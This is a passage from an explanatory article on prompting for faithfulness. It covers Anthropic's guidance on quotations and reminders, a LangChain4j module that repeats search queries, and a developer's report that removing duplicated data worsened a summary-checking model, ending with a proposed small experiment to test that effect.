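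A more specific guide, Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, shows that the right use of quotations depends on the purpose. Fable 5.1 is more likely than its predecessor to copy source passages into a summary without marking them as quotations. The guide suggests giving the model an example answer that rewords almost everything and marks the one phrase it quotes. This is compatible with the advice to quote first, because a model can collect exact quotations as evidence and then write the answer in its own words.

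For very long conversations, Anthropic advises developers to put reminders in the user's messages. For agents, the Fable 5.1 guide describes a reminder that doesn't accumulate. After each round of results, the developer's program adds a new copy of a one-sentence instruction, and Anthropic's system hides the older copies from the model. The model therefore sees only one copy, always near the end of the context. The guide's example is an instruction to request several files together, which saves time but is unrelated to faithfulness. Anthropic gives no figures on how well either kind of reminder works.

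The same guide recommends that programs shortening a long conversation keep the user's requirements close to their original wording and condense the model's explanations much further. Hong and colleagues' program does something similar.

Newer models may need less reminding. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* describes Fable 5 as able to apply a user's context throughout tasks that take days, where earlier models might have lost track. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80% of the standing instructions in its coding tool for models such as Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Anthropic has an interest in presenting its new models as easy to use, and coding evaluations don't show whether a model would follow a particular clause in a source document.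 Still, the result is a good reason to retest old reminders before carrying them over to a new model.

### A library that doubles the search query

The benchmark gains from full repetition led developers to build it into software. LangChain4j's *Prompt Repetition* describes an optional module for a Java library for building applications on language models. The module can send the user's text to the model twice, but when an application retrieves documents, the module repeats only the search query, and the model receives the documents and the question once.

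This choice avoids doubling the long part of the prompt and every distractor in it, but gives up the benefit measured in the experiments on full repetition. Those experiments tested whether models answered better, not whether search programs found better passages. In a keyword search that adds up a score for each word in the query, doubling the query doubles every document's score and leaves their order unchanged. A search based on embeddings could improve, as it did for some models Springer and colleagues tested, but most of that gain disappeared after further training.

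The module's automatic mode skips text that already contains a repetition, very long inputs, and prompts that seem to ask for explicit reasoning. The example code sets the length limit at 8,000 characters, a small fraction of a thirty-page agreement. The length and reasoning exceptions fit the evidence that repetition helps less in long contexts and in reasoning mode. But the reasoning check, as described, examines the prompt, so it could miss a model that reasons by default. According to Anthropic, reasoning is always on in some of its current models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5.

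LangChain4j labels the module experimental and tells developers to test it on their own tasks. Its documentation reports no measurements beyond the original study's, so the module is evidence that developers were interested in repetition, but not that repetition works in their products.

### Duplicated data in a checking task

Panter (2026), in *Working Notes*, describes an accidental finding that bears more directly on faithfulness. A model without reasoning was checking another model's summary against text from several sources. Panter's team discovered that their program was inserting some of the data twice. They removed the extra copy to shorten the prompt and were surprised that the results got worse.

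The second copy may have helped the model compare the summary with the sources. But the program duplicated only part of the data, so the copy may also have given that part extra weight, as in the experiments on repetition bias. Removing the copy also shifted the remaining text. Panter gives no figures and was still running a controlled comparison when the post appeared.

Reports like these describe real work, which benchmarks often don't, but they are a biased sample. A developer who removes a duplicate and sees no change has little reason to write about it. The model may also have changed in the meantime, because companies can update a model without changing the name developers use for it. Chance is a particular problem in conversations. Laban and colleagues found a gap of about 50 points out of 100 between good and bad runs of the same task when it was revealed in pieces. A tenant who pastes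 clause 14 again and gets a better answer might have got one just by asking again.

A team in Panter's position could settle most of this with a small experiment. It could take human-checked summaries, change "sixty" to "thirty" in half of them, and randomly assign each one to a prompt with or without the duplicated data. A third prompt could duplicate an unrelated passage of the same length. All three prompts should go to the same fixed version of the model during the same week. The team would then count how many of the planted errors the model catches with each prompt and how often it flags a correct summary.
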